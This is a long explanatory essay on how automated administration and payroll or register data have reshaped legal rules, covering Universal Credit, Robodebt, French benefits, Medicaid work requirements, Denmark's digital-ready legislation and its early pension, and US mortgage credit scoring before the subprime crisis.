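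The claimants still won, on a different ground. A court can find a minister's decision irrational if no reasonable minister could have made it, but courts seldom reach that conclusion about benefits policy. Rose did so here because the harm was serious, arbitrary and predictable from a calendar. The rule also discouraged work, which the benefit was supposed to encourage. She noted that ministers had already amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". The unlawful act was their refusal to correct this problem once they knew about it.

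Papers from the design stage suggest that a more flexible rule was possible. In January 2012 the responsible minister wanted to let people on monthly pay align their assessment periods with their payday, but officials dropped the idea after further work. Officials also told the minister that the computer might be able to flag unusually large changes in earnings for investigation, but the department never built this in. Meers concludes that ministers poorly understood what the system could do. On this evidence, some of the rigidity came from choices made during the project, not from the limits of computers in general.

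### The amendment, and the people it left out

The department accepted the judgment. *The Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) replaced regulation 61 again from 16 November 2020. When an employer pays someone monthly and reports two payments in one assessment period, officials may now count one of them in a different period. The regulations kept the rule that no report means no earnings, along with its exceptions. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) puts the share of working claimants affected at less than 1%.

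Staff made the adjustment by hand at first. It has run automatically since August 2021, according to Child Poverty Action Group's *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay*. Fourteen months earlier, the department had lost a case in which its witnesses said that automation would mean rebuilding the calculator from scratch. Either they had overstated the difficulty or engineers found an easier way once the law required one.

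The amendment did not apply to earlier months, and the department argued that the old calculation still applied to them. The Upper Tribunal disagreed in 2023, in the case of a hospital records assistant who had received no Universal Credit for four assessment periods. The department had to decide those awards again, lawfully.

People on four-weekly pay got no such correction. Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week as a carer for her grandmother at the minimum rate of £8.21 an hour, and her employer paid her every 28 days. Her case, the Court of Appeal's *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021), concerned the benefit cap, a ceiling on the total benefits that a household can receive. The cap does not apply in a month when a claimant's earnings reach the pay for 16 hours a week at the minimum rate. The regulations convert this to a monthly amount:

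16 × £8.21 × 52 ÷ 12 = £569.23

Pantellerisco was paid £525.44 every four weeks (16 hours × £8.21 × 4). She worked the hours in the formula at the rate in the formula, but her pay was £43.79 short of the earnings threshold in 11 months out of 12, and in each of those months the cap reduced her award by about £490. In the remaining month, two paydays fell in one assessment period and she passed the test easily.

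A High Court judge thought the reasoning in Johnson's case applied even more strongly to four-weekly pay. The Court of Appeal disagreed and upheld the rule. It saw Johnson's problem as a quirk of banking dates in a scheme designed for monthly pay, while four-weekly pay did not fit the monthly period at all. To correct that, the department would have to credit people with wages they had not yet received. Officials warned that this would be hard to do reliably for people with several jobs or changing hours. Employers' returns include a field for pay frequency, but the department did not use it to calculate awards.

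The court said the difficulty was more fundamental than automation and that ministers should weigh it. Still, the two cases fit the pattern of other Universal Credit repairs, in which the department corrected only the problem it could isolate. The Social Security Advisory Committee asked why the 2020 amendment left out four-weekly pay. Officials answered that those workers did not lose a work allowance because every month contained at least one payday, which addressed Johnson's loss but not Pantellerisco's.

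The High Court judge had said the rules treated Pantellerisco "as if she were not working enough". Lord Justice Underhill also corrected this description, explaining that the threshold concerned how much money she received. The comparable test in the old tax credit system had counted hours. Under an hours test, Pantellerisco could have argued that payroll data did not reliably reflect her hours because she was paid every four weeks. But ministers had based the legal test on money received, so the payroll data correctly showed that she had fallen short.

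### What the payroll feed caused in Britain

The way benefits count income has changed. Under the older benefits, tax credits were based on income over a whole year, and Income Support officials converted monthly pay to a weekly figure by multiplying by 12 and dividing by 52, so an early payday made little difference. Counting whatever an employer reports within a month is much easier to automate than deciding which weeks a payment covers.

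The evidence on why the government adopted this rule is mixed. A submission to the minister in January 2012 recommended counting actual receipts to "reflect the cash flow into the household", an aim a government could have even if it kept paper files. Ministers also chose monthly assessment because most employees were paid monthly and because they wanted claimants to get used to monthly budgeting. The department's 2020 memorandum adds a computing reason, which is that payroll reports let the system adjust an award each month without asking the claimant for figures or making a separate decision about earnings.

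The benefit cap's move from an hours test to an earnings test is more clearly linked to the data. Carol Krahé, the civil servant responsible for the policy, gave the court six reasons for the change. One was that payroll reports allow automatic calculation, while Universal Credit was "not designed to collect information regarding number of hours worked".

Krahé was defending the policy in litigation, though, and the other five reasons matter too. For example, an earnings test lets people work fewer hours if they find a better-paid job. Automation contributed to the change, but the government might have adopted the earnings test without the feed.

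Under the new arrangement, claimants no longer have to guess a year's earnings in advance. Employees usually don't have to report their wages, and an award can rise within weeks of a fall in pay. This is probably an improvement for someone with one steady job and a payday in the middle of the assessment period.

It is harder to show that the department became more accurate overall. Griffiths reports that it overpaid 9.4% of Universal Credit in 2019/20, the highest rate for any benefit and close to the tax credits record of 9.7%. That figure covers many kinds of error, such as undeclared savings or partners, so it is weak evidence about payroll data in particular. Disputes about earnings are more relevant, and they rose fourfold between 2017 and 2018, affecting up to 5,700 people a month. The tax authority acknowledged data quality problems in about 10% of payroll schemes. Self-employed people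 still have to report their own earnings every month.

### Australia: averages first, then a new definition

In Australia, practice changed before the law did. The law required a benefit recipient's earnings to be measured each fortnight, while the tax office held annual totals. To compare the two, the scheme known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, divided annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in each fortnight unless the person could prove otherwise.

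Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. Their annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under the scheme's calculation, they had concealed A$1,000 in each of their 13 fortnights on benefits and had to repay some of the benefit. The average is accurate only for people whose pay never changes, which is unlikely for people who move on and off benefits.

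A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It later refunded people who had paid these debts.

Robodebt meets the first two parts of the test. The statute stayed the same, but the rule in use moved from fortnightly earnings toward the annual data that the government held. The cause is harder to isolate, because staff had sometimes used averages before, generally with more checking, and ministers wanted the savings they expected from debt recovery. Automation let the government apply averaging to hundreds of thousands of people without paying staff to obtain their payslips, so both money and automation contributed to the change.

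Until December 2020, recipients had to report what they earned in a fortnight even if their employer had not yet paid it, and they often had to calculate the amount from their hours and hourly rates. A separate 2020 law changed the definition of employment income so that it counts when the employer pays it. The new definition matches what appears on a payslip and in Single Touch Payroll, the system through which Australian employers report wages to the tax office.

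The government gave payroll reporting as one of its reasons for the new definition of income. It announced the change in its 2019 budget, as part of a plan to automate income reporting with Single Touch Payroll data, and expected to save about A$2.1 billion over five years. It announced this months before it conceded the Robodebt case, so the change was not a response to that defeat.

This is a clearer example of drift in a rule's text than Universal Credit, because Parliament amended an existing definition, the new one matched the payroll record, and the government had linked the two from the start. The government also argued that the new rule would be simpler for recipients, which is plausible, since copying a figure from a payslip is easier than calculating wages that haven't arrived. The benefits agency now fills in the payroll figure where it has one, and the recipient checks it before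 submitting the report, which gives them a chance to catch an error before it affects their payment.

### France: a payslip figure made for benefits

France changed the payslip instead. Recipients of the *revenu de solidarité active*, a minimum income, or the *prime d'activité*, a supplement for low earners, declare their income every three months. French payslips already showed several net amounts, including taxable pay and the sum that reaches the bank account. Neither was quite what the benefits agencies needed, and claimants often entered the wrong amount.

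Since July 2023 employers have had to show a further figure, the *montant net social* (net social amount), which is roughly gross pay minus compulsory social contributions. Employers also send it to the state in their monthly payroll returns. After a trial in five départements, the agencies began using it nationwide in March 2025 to pre-fill claimants' declarations. Claimants still have to check the form and can correct it.

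The government adapted payroll data to the benefit rule at least as much as the reverse. It made employers calculate a figure intended for benefits rather than using taxable pay, which was already on the computer. This imposed a cost on every employer, including those whose staff claim nothing. An agency that wants to automate can therefore sometimes improve its records instead of simplifying its rules, if it can make others produce the data.

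A declaration used to cover income from the three months immediately before it. Under the new system, it covers three months ending one month earlier, because payroll returns for the latest month may not have arrived yet. Someone whose wages suddenly fall may therefore wait longer for the benefit to rise.

Ministers justified the reform as a way to reduce mistakes and fraud and improve access to benefits. Fewer mistakes directly help claimants, who can otherwise face repayment demands because they copied the wrong line from a payslip. Better access is a weaker argument for pre-filled declarations, since they do little for people who never apply.

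### Medicaid: $580 in place of 80 hours

The United States will soon use monthly income as evidence of work. States that have extended Medicaid to more adults must introduce a work requirement for many of them by 1 January 2027. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) published the details in June 2026 in *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals*. CMS expects the requirement to apply in 43 states and the District of Columbia, according to McDermott+'s *CMS drops interim final rule implementing Medicaid work requirements*.

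A person can comply by completing 80 hours a month of work, community service or an approved work programme, or a combination of these. They can also comply by enrolling in education at least half time, or by earning at least 80 times the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which CMS (2026) puts at $580 a month for 2026.

The number of hours it takes to earn $580 depends on the wage. Someone on the federal minimum wage has to work the full 80 hours, but it takes about 39 hours at $15 an hour and about 19 at $30. If two people in similar jobs each work 40 hours a month, the one earning $15 an hour complies, while the one earning $10 needs another 40 hours of approved activity. Using income as a proxy for hours therefore favours people with higher wages and people in places where wages are high.

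The British benefit cap uses almost the same formula, multiplying hours by a minimum wage, but it tests only earnings. The American rule also accepts proof of hours, so a worker in Pantellerisco's position, with enough hours but slightly too little pay in the month, could still qualify. It also lets seasonal workers average their income over six months. Robodebt used averaging to create debts, but here it can keep people insured through months without work. For example, a fruit picker who earns $3,480 in one summer and nothing in the rest of the six months averages exactly $580 a month.

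On the three questions, Medicaid is the weakest case of the four. It had no earlier national requirement based on hours alone, so the income test is part of a new norm rather than a change to an old one. The test suits automatic checking because states already use wage records to decide who qualifies for Medicaid. The 2025 statute also requires states, where possible, to use available information such as payroll data before asking people for documents. Automation is therefore a plausible motive for the income test, but legislators may also have thought that someone earning $580 a month was working enough, regardless of hours.

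Some workers could benefit greatly. When Arkansas introduced a Medicaid work requirement in 2018, more than 18,000 people lost their coverage within months, many because they had not reported their activities to the state. Under the new rule, a worker whose wages appear in state records may not have to report anything. A volunteer, or a cleaner whose clients pay in cash, will probably still have to document the 80 hours.

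## Laws drafted so that computers can decide cases

Australia amended one definition of income to match its payroll records. Denmark has made this kind of drafting a general policy. In January 2018 all parties in the Danish parliament agreed that new laws should be "digital-ready", meaning that authorities can administer them wholly or partly by computer. *Agreement on digital-ready legislation*, from the government's digitisation agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), gives the terms in English. Most of the systems check registers and apply fixed criteria, and few people would call them AI.

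### The 2018 agreement

The parties adopted seven principles for laws proposed from July 2018 onwards.

| Principle | What drafters should do |
|---|---|
| Simple, clear rules | Avoid vague concepts and long lists of exceptions |
| Digital communication | Let authorities deal with people online, and offer an alternative to those who can't |
| Automated case processing | Use objective criteria where they make sense |
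| Uniform concepts and reuse of data | Adopt the definitions that public registers already use |
| Secure data handling | Plan how authorities will protect personal data |
| Public infrastructure | Use existing systems, such as the state's digital mailbox and its income register |
| Prevention of fraud and errors | Let authorities check information against registers |

The principles on automation and on reuse of data affect a law's content the most. A criterion is objective, in the Danish sense, if nobody has to exercise judgment to decide whether a person meets it. Under the principle on data, if a register already holds data close to the legal concept, drafters should word the law so that authorities can use them. If not, drafters should consider a similar concept for which data exist. Officials elsewhere redefine facts to fit their data without much discussion, but Danish drafters are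 instructed in writing to consider doing so.

Under the same text, legislators should use objective rules only "when it makes sense and when no professional discretion is required". The parties gave child welfare and support for marginalised people as examples of cases that need a professional's judgment. They hoped that automating easy cases would give specialists more time for such cases.

Each ministry must assess how its bill will work in practice, including its effects on IT systems, staff and data protection. If the bill departs from a principle, the ministry must explain why in the accompanying notes. A small secretariat comments on drafts before the public consultation. Røhl, Plesner and Motzfeldt (2025) write in *Digitaliseringsklar lovgivning i Danmark* that these duties have little legal force. A law that ignores the principles is still valid, and the researchers know of no ministry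 that has been sanctioned for a poor assessment.

The parties had practical reasons, complaining that several public IT projects had run late and over budget because legislators had given too little thought to implementation. The law professor Michael Gøtze connects the agreement with failures such as EFI, an automated system for collecting public debts. *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law* (Gøtze, 2024) gives the estimated cost of cleaning up after EFI as 1.5 billion kroner, or about €200 million. After such a failure, a government might simplify its laws even if it did not want to automate anything further.

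### Criteria that drafters replaced

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* gives drafters an example of an objective criterion. Instead of "majority of the year", which officials might interpret differently, a law can refer to "more than 250 calendar days per year". But a majority of the year is 183 days, so someone who spends 200 days in Denmark would meet the first test and fail the second. A computer could apply a 183-day threshold just as easily, so precision did not require the stricter number. The example is only an illustration, but it shows how changing a rule's form can also change its substance.

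The guidance also describes a gentler method, in which officials turn the regular patterns in past decisions into main criteria and keep discretion for a "residual group" that the criteria do not cover. Suppose officials have always approved parking permits for applicants who use a wheelchair. The law could grant the permit automatically to anyone with a wheelchair on record, while an official continued to consider everyone else. Nobody would lose a permit, and most applicants would get one sooner.

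Denmark's low-emission zones are a clearer case of a law changing to suit a machine. Police used to check diesel lorries and buses for a windscreen sticker. When parliament extended the requirements to more vehicles, it also allowed cameras to read number plates and look them up in the vehicle register. The register lists owners, but a camera cannot reliably tell who is driving, so parliament made the owner liable unless the driver accepts responsibility. A government memo, *Reducing administrative burdens with digital-ready legislation* (2020), explains that liability was changed so that the authorities could send out fines automatically. Roadside checks would still have been possible, but officials expected them to cost more and work less well.

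Parliament has also changed the law to cope with bad data. Danish authorities had recorded people's public debts in different and sometimes deficient ways, leaving almost 24 million records to sort out. A law from the same parliamentary session lets the tax ministry apply standard assumptions to a debt when there is reasonable doubt about the recorded information. It also gives the state longer to collect. According to the memo, the alternatives were to abandon many of the claims or check all the records by hand. The state can now take money out of debtors' wages even when a record is doubtful.

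Procedural rights can change for similar reasons. In 2012 the tax authority made almost 900,000 set-offs, in which it kept money it owed people to cover their debts. A bill that the guidance holds up as an example let it do this without hearing the debtor first, because individual hearings would conflict with the computerised process. Debtors could object afterwards. According to the bill's notes, the tax tribunal decided only 132 complaints that year and upheld four of them, wholly or partly. This may mean that nearly all the set-offs were correct or that few debtors knew how to complain.

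Some of the new criteria help people. Many Danish public services require an online application, and each authority used to decide what evidence could excuse someone from this. Since 2023, an exemption from the state's digital mailbox has been enough, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Afdækning af indsatsen for digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* (2025), a review of the policy. A person who struggles with computers no longer has to prove it to every office, if the service can accept applications another way.

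### What the evaluations measured

The first full assessment, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021), covers the parliamentary sessions of 2018–19 and 2019–20. Ministries submitted 519 bills, and the secretariat commented on 218 of them. Among the bills the secretariat received, the share that followed the principle on automated processing rose from 9% in the first session to 31% in the second, and the share that followed the principle on shared concepts and data rose from 14% to 26%.

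Some of this increase may come from record-keeping. Over the same year, the share of bills for which the secretariat identified relevant effects on citizens rose from 3% to 30%, and the share with relevant data protection issues rose from 6% to 35%. Danish legislation is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. It seems more likely that the staff started checking for these things more carefully.

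The 2025 review estimates that ministries adopt about 80% of the secretariat's recommendations wholly or partly. But much of the advice concerns the notes to a bill rather than its criteria. In one response, the secretariat suggested that a ministry explain whether people would be told that their application had become invalid. A ministry can follow such advice without changing any rule, so the 80% figure does not measure drift in the text of laws.

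The evidence behind the 2021 evaluation is also thin. Eight of the 16 senior officials the secretariat invited gave interviews, and 36 of 87 legislative drafters completed its survey. To find out whether its advice had changed a bill, the secretariat asked the employee responsible for that bill to compare the two versions. Nobody counted how many discretionary provisions had become objective ones, or made the same count for laws passed before 2018. The evaluation also did not test whether decisions had become more accurate or whether specialists had more time for difficult cases.

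It found two limits on the policy's reach. Senior officials explained that politicians have usually settled a reform's main content before anyone drafts the bill, and by then it is too late to choose criteria with the computer in mind. Only 10 of the 100 bills in the second session reached the secretariat by its deadline, six weeks before public consultation. Ministries have also done little about older laws. Five of the eight senior officials reported no systematic review of their ministry's existing legislation, and in 2025 Digitaliseringsstyrelsen found that no ministry was yet reviewing its old laws systematically.

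The changes are also hard to attribute to automation because, as senior officials told the evaluators, the seven principles closely resemble the ordinary ideals of good legal drafting. Lawyers would try to use one word for each concept and avoid needless exceptions even if no computer were involved. These ideals can explain many of the smaller improvements, but they don't easily explain liability for vehicle owners.

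### Arne's pension

The early pension was a favourable test for the policy because its supporters wanted objective criteria from the start. In the 2019 election campaign, the Social Democrats promised that people with very long working lives could retire up to three years early. Their posters and leaflets featured Arne Juhl, a 59-year-old brewery worker, and Danes still call the benefit the "Arne pension". The party won and formed a minority government.

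Politicians could have tied the pension to an assessment of each applicant's health. The previous government had set up a different benefit, the senior pension, which depends on how much a person can still work. The Social Democrats wanted a pension that people could claim as of right, so they insisted on objective criteria. Under a health test, Juhl would have needed medical evidence and an official who found it convincing. The pension instead uses years in work as a proxy for being worn out, so anyone with enough of them qualifies, however healthy or ill they are.

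This was a political choice about who should have power over the applicant, and it would have made sense even with paper files. But automation also mattered. In their October 2020 deal, the government and two other parties specified online applications and as much automated processing as possible. They also discussed in some detail which registers could supply the data.

In 2022, people who had spent 42 years in the labour market by the age of 61 could retire one year early. Those with 43 years could retire two years early, and those with 44 could retire three years early. This main rule looks easy to program, but the law also had to define a year in the labour market.

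The best available records came from ATP, a compulsory pension scheme set up in 1964. Contributions depend roughly on hours worked, so the drafters used them to estimate how much someone had worked each year. For years from 1978, an adult who paid two-thirds of a full year's contribution earned credit for the whole year, while for 1971 to 1977 half was enough.

Where ATP records were missing, the drafters used hours worked. For the period since 1993, an adult earns one and a half months of credit for each month with at least 117 hours of work. Eight such months make a full year, which matches the two-thirds rule for contributions. But a 16-year-old with the same hours earns only one month of credit. The law has further rules for apprentices, self-employed people, parents on leave and people who worked abroad. A separate order on how to calculate and document the credit adds 64 sections.

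Røhl and colleagues conclude that the rules became complicated because people's working lives are complicated. Counting only ATP contributions would have been simpler, but before September 1977, for example, the scheme took no contributions for workers under 18. Someone who started in a factory at 16 would have lost those early years, even though the pension was meant for such people. The legislators accepted a rule that was harder to automate so that it would cover the right people, which is the opposite of drifting toward rules that machines can enforce easily.

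They had also overestimated the register data. Far more applicants than expected had to supplement it with old documents, many of them from the Danish National Archives, where staff generally had to search by hand. A tax statement from the 1970s might give a person's income without showing whether it came from wages or benefits, and only wages counted as work. The law on archives did not allow staff to put pension applicants ahead of other people. Delays could cost applicants money, because the date of the application affected when the pension could start. In November 2021 parliament passed a second law, which gave these applicants priority and gave the archives 12.1 million kroner to help them.

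The objective criteria still required judgment. Officials no longer had to decide whether someone was worn out, but they had to decide whether an old payslip or an employer's statement proved enough hours of work. In 2023 the national appeals board published a ruling on five refusals or partial refusals and corrected the pension authority's reading of the rules in every case. In one of them, the authority had converted a person's old income into hours at 36.21 kroner an hour when the correct rate was 32.84. At the wrong rate, someone who had earned 3,284 kroner would get credit for about 91 hours of work instead of 100. In another case, the board estimated the applicant's hours from average pay in the building trade and found that the applicant qualified for the full three years.

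The rule on other income went wrong because of a drafting oversight. Recipients may work, but in 2024 the pension fell by 64% of any earnings above 26,200 kroner a year, according to borger.dk's *Early retirement pension*. The law had to settle when a wage counts, the question that caused so much trouble in Universal Credit. ATP, which runs the system, asked for the date on which income becomes taxable, since the national income register always shows it. The ministry agreed in its reply to the consultation. But nobody corrected the notes to the bill, which still referred to the period when the person did the work, and officials later decided they could not ignore those notes. The computer therefore has to use an assumed month for each wage and make a provisional payment.

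The accident may benefit some pensioners. Suppose someone works overtime in December, retires on 1 January and receives the overtime pay later in January. Under the taxable-date rule, the pay could reduce the January pension, but under the rule Denmark ended up with, it counts as December income and does not affect the pension.

Haste helps explain why the law was only partly suitable for a computer. The public consultation lasted two weeks, and the government introduced the bill on the day the consultation closed. The pension also depended on records up to half a century old, which most benefits do not. For both reasons, the case is a poor guide to how often digital-ready drafting fails. But the law fell short even though the politicians wanted objective criteria, the agreement required them to think about automation, and the computer system's operator told them which definition it needed.

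### Equal treatment

Discretion gives officials power over people who need something from them. An applicant who writes well or has a persuasive doctor may do better than an equally deserving one who doesn't. A clear rule limits this. Applicants can work out in advance whether they qualify, and if an official refuses them, they can point to the condition they have met. Officials also have less opportunity to act on a dislike of an applicant. This defence of clear rules is older than computers, but automation strengthens it because software applies the same test every day in every office.

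Objective rules can also speed up payments. During the pandemic, parliament gave 1,000 kroner to everyone who had received certain public benefits for April 2020. Because the test was objective and the data were already in registers, the authorities paid about 2.2 million people within eight days. People whom the registers had missed could apply separately. Assessing each person's need would have taken far longer, and might have cost more than it was worth, since the differences in need were small.

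But equal treatment also means treating different cases differently, and a rule can only distinguish cases by the facts it mentions. Under the 2022 criteria, for example, a healthy office manager who has worked for 44 years could retire three years early, while a bricklayer of the same age with ruined knees and 41 years of work could not use the scheme at all. Every office in Denmark would give the same answer, and it would be wrong every time if the purpose of the pension is to help people who have worn themselves out.

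A defender of the policy can reply that the bricklayer may still apply for the senior pension, where an official does consider health. Denmark kept that scheme when it added the new rule, and the 2020 deal also improved it. Having both schemes seems to be the best way to combine the two kinds of fairness, so long as the discretionary one keeps enough money and staff to work properly.

A rule can be objective enough for a computer to apply but too complicated for the people it affects to predict the outcome. A person can easily check whether they are 61, but few could apply the ATP fractions, the monthly hours and the 64 further sections to a working life that began in 1977. During preparations for the second law, officials acknowledged that many applicants struggled to understand what they were entitled to.

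### The objections from law and from the workplace

Danish lawyers have traditionally held that administrative law is neutral about technology, so a citizen has the same right to a hearing, to reasons and to a proper investigation whether an official handles the case by hand or with software. The parliamentary ombudsman has defended this position, but Gøtze argues that it no longer fully describes Danish law. The general rights may be unchanged, but they apply to statutes that legislators increasingly write for computers. Some recent tax laws also directly reduce protections such as the right to an administrative appeal.

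If a law refers to the "majority of the year" and an official has to interpret it, a person can use the hearing to explain that they were abroad for medical treatment. If the law requires more than 250 days, the hearing can only establish the number of days. The person still has a right to be heard, but they can say less that is useful. Gøtze fears that simpler laws will fit the variety of people and businesses less well.

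One reply is that parliament has always been free to choose precise rules, and citizens have never had a right to vague ones. Gøtze accepts that digital-ready laws bring efficiency and more equal treatment. Under the agreement, ministries should keep discretion where professionals need it. Courts and other legal bodies have also responded to automation. *Developing Administrative Law into Handling the Challenges of Digital Government in Denmark* describes principles, such as "administrative law by design", that developed after faulty programs led to unlawful decisions. These principles can help ensure that a program follows the law, but they do much less for someone whose complaint is that the law itself left out their circumstances.

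Gøtze also points out that no expert report or published research supports the agreement, and that it never went through the consultation required for legislation. The ombudsman cannot review it because it is a political deal. These are fair criticisms of how the policy began, but they do not show how much discretion Danish law has lost. Gøtze's article is a legal analysis and does not measure that loss.

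The sociological objection is that automation depends on a supply of routine tasks, and that organisations with too few create more by removing the parts of a law that call for professional judgment. Justesen and Plesner make this argument in *From discretion to algorithms* (2018), a study of documents and interviews with public managers. They found that this material consistently portrayed people as slow, biased and prone to error. Yet employees still had to correct mistakes in automatic decisions and help citizens use the self-service websites that were supposed to save work.

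If this is right, specialists may not move to difficult cases as promised, because repairs and computer support take up the time. Supporters of the policy can answer that mistakes in manual systems also need correcting, and that early problems may fade as the software improves. The study cannot settle this, since managers' accounts do not show how much time staff saved or lost. The official evaluation could have measured it, but relied on officials' general impressions instead.

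### Beyond Denmark

Other governments have copied parts of the Danish approach. Norway opened a national resource centre for digital-friendly legislation in 2020. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, Norway also has seven principles, but they deal mainly with the drafting process, such as working together and involving users. Germany's *Digitalcheck* uses five principles. German ministries must describe the digital aspects of a bill, and they have tools for diagramming the procedure it would create. Drafters can use such a diagram to find an unnecessary signature requirement and remove it without changing the criteria for a benefit.

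The European Commission has put all its new legislative proposals through a digital check since 2025. The narrower Interoperable Europe Act, which took effect in 2024, aims to help public bodies in different countries exchange and reuse data, for example when someone studies or works abroad. Since January 2025, public bodies have had to assess how binding requirements for cross-border digital services would affect such exchanges before setting them. This duty gives them a reason to agree on common definitions, but it does not require them to replace discretion with objective criteria.

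The practice of checking whether new laws can be administered digitally is clearly spreading, but it is much less certain that the laws themselves are becoming easier to administer that way. Denmark has had this policy the longest, and even there the evidence consists of a few striking examples and some weak statistics.

"Rules as code" goes further than any of these checks. Its advocates want governments to write a version of the law that a computer can run, ideally while they are still drafting the text. New Zealand is among the countries that have explored the idea. Rules as code could solve part of the problem the West Point students faced when they had to decide for themselves how to count speeding offences. If drafters and programmers worked together, they would find such gaps early, and parliament could decide how many tickets one journey should produce.

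The same method could also increase the pressure toward rules that suit machines. A word such as "reasonable" would now delay the drafters themselves, and they could replace it with a number in both the law and the program. A residual group of cases like the one in the Danish guidance would avoid this, but the state would have to keep paying officials to decide them.

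## Credit: scores, cut-offs and the information lenders stop collecting

Since the 1990s, a three-digit credit score has replaced much of what American mortgage lenders used to mean by a creditworthy borrower. This happened without a policy like Denmark's, which requires ministries to explain in writing why a bill doesn't suit a computer. Borrowers eventually repay their loans or default, so economists can check what happened when lenders stopped asking certain questions. The systems involved are mostly statistical formulas and underwriting software with hand-written rules, which are much simpler than current AI.

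### From repayment records to a cut-off

To build a score, a company takes the credit files of many past borrowers and labels each borrower good or bad according to what they did next, such as whether they missed payments. It then fits a formula that predicts the label from the facts that were in the file beforehand. In logistic regression, a common method, each fact raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds that the borrower will turn out good:

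ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are facts such as the number of missed payments, and the b's are the weights that best fit past records. The company then converts the odds into points. Suppose, on an invented scale, that 600 points means 15 good borrowers for each bad one and every 40 points doubles the odds. A score of 620 means odds of about 21.2 to 1, or a 4.50% chance of turning out bad. At 619 the chance is 4.58%.

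The lender still has to choose a cut-off, which depends on its own finances as well as on the borrower. If it earns $1,000 on each good loan and loses $19,000 on each bad one, it breaks even at odds of 19 good loans to 1 bad, or about 614 points on this scale. If the lender's own borrowing becomes cheaper, it can lower the cut-off and accept some people it would have rejected before, even though their scores are the same.

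The best-known American credit score is FICO, named after the Fair Isaac Corporation. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) explain in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that the score ranks people by their chance of a "negative credit event" within two years, which can be anything from one missed payment to bankruptcy. It ignores income and assets. Mortgages often run for 30 years, and earlier research they cite found that the score's power to predict mortgage defaults fell by about a quarter over a window of three to five years. FICO therefore only approximates what a mortgage lender wants to know.

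Lenders used to rely much more on opinions of a borrower's character. Josh Lauer's *Creditworthy* (2017) describes nineteenth-century American credit agencies that collected local reports on whether a merchant was honest, sober and hard-working. Loan officers later combined such impressions with pay, savings and past debts. Fair Isaac introduced its general-purpose credit score in 1989, and mortgage lenders began adopting it in the mid-1990s.

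In a 1995 letter quoted by Bubb and Kaufman in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, told lenders that a credit score below 620 was a strong sign that the borrower "does not show sufficient willingness to repay as agreed", unless there were extenuating circumstances. Lenders had previously assessed willingness to repay by judging the borrower's character, and now they were to infer it largely from the score.

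Before credit scoring, a loan officer's impression of an applicant could include prejudice about race, sex or marital status. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 partly because lenders routinely treated women as worse risks. Scores based on repayment records can still disadvantage groups that have had less access to credit, but they leave lenders less room to refuse someone because of a bad impression at an interview. The aim of treating applicants equally is therefore a rival explanation for the switch to scores.

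### Information that buyers cannot check

A lender can record hard information as numbers and pass it on without loss. Credit scores are hard information, and so is the loan-to-value ratio, the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Soft information is harder to pass on. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a summary of the work by Rajan and colleagues, gives the security of a borrower's job and any upcoming expenses as examples. Another example is a lender's suspicion that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house.

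The distinction matters most when lenders sell their loans. In securitisation, a lender sells mortgages to a buyer who bundles them into securities for investors. The investors can see each borrower's score, but they can't check whether a loan officer held a careful interview, so they can't pay more for loans that had one.

In this invented example, 1,000 people with a score of 610 apply for loans. Eight hundred have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, while 200 have insecure jobs and a 30% chance. An interview costs $200 and always reveals which group an applicant is in. A lender that interviews everybody and lends only to people with secure jobs can expect 40 defaults in 800 loans, or 5%. An analyst who fits a model to those loans will conclude that a score of 610 means a 5% risk.

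If the lender stops interviewing and lends to all 1,000 applicants, 40 from the first group and 60 from the second will default. The default rate will be 10%, although the model still predicts 5%. The applicants and the accuracy of their scores haven't changed. The model's prediction was correct for people who had a score of 610 and had passed an interview, but the data never included the interview results.

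The interviews are worth the money only if the lender bears enough of the losses. Suppose a default costs $20,000 and a repaid loan earns $3,000. Turning away the 200 riskier applicants avoids $1.2 million in losses and gives up $420,000 in earnings from the 140 who would have repaid, a net gain of $780,000. The interviews cost $200,000, so they are worthwhile for a lender that keeps its loans. But a lender that sells 90% of its loans gets only about $78,000 of the gain and still pays the full cost. Interviewing loses money for a lender that sells more than about 74% of its loans, or a smaller share if it also earns a profit on each sale.

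Rajan and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. In their model, the lender gathers soft information when it sells a small enough share of its loans and relies entirely on hard information when it sells a large enough share. Investors expect the lender to stop checking, so they pay less for the loans. But people who still use a default model from the earlier period are unpleasantly surprised.

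Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that statistical relationships may fail when people change their behaviour in response to new conditions. It is closely related to Goodhart's law, but here the lenders, not the borrowers they measure, change their behaviour.

### Why default models missed so many defaults

Rajan and colleagues tested this on American subprime mortgages (loans to people with damaged or weak credit records) issued from 1997 to 2006. Their database covered more than 90% of securitised subprime loans. Over those years, the securitised share of new subprime loans rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

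The FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio alone explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Borrowers with the same score were also getting more similar rates, and the spread narrowed much faster at scores below 600, where soft information should matter most. This fits with lenders having stopped adjusting rates for things they learned about individual borrowers.

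They then fitted a model of default within two years to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later loans. Among loans from 2004, 13.9% defaulted, but the model had predicted about 6.1%. Falling house prices can't explain that error, because national prices did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007. The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores.

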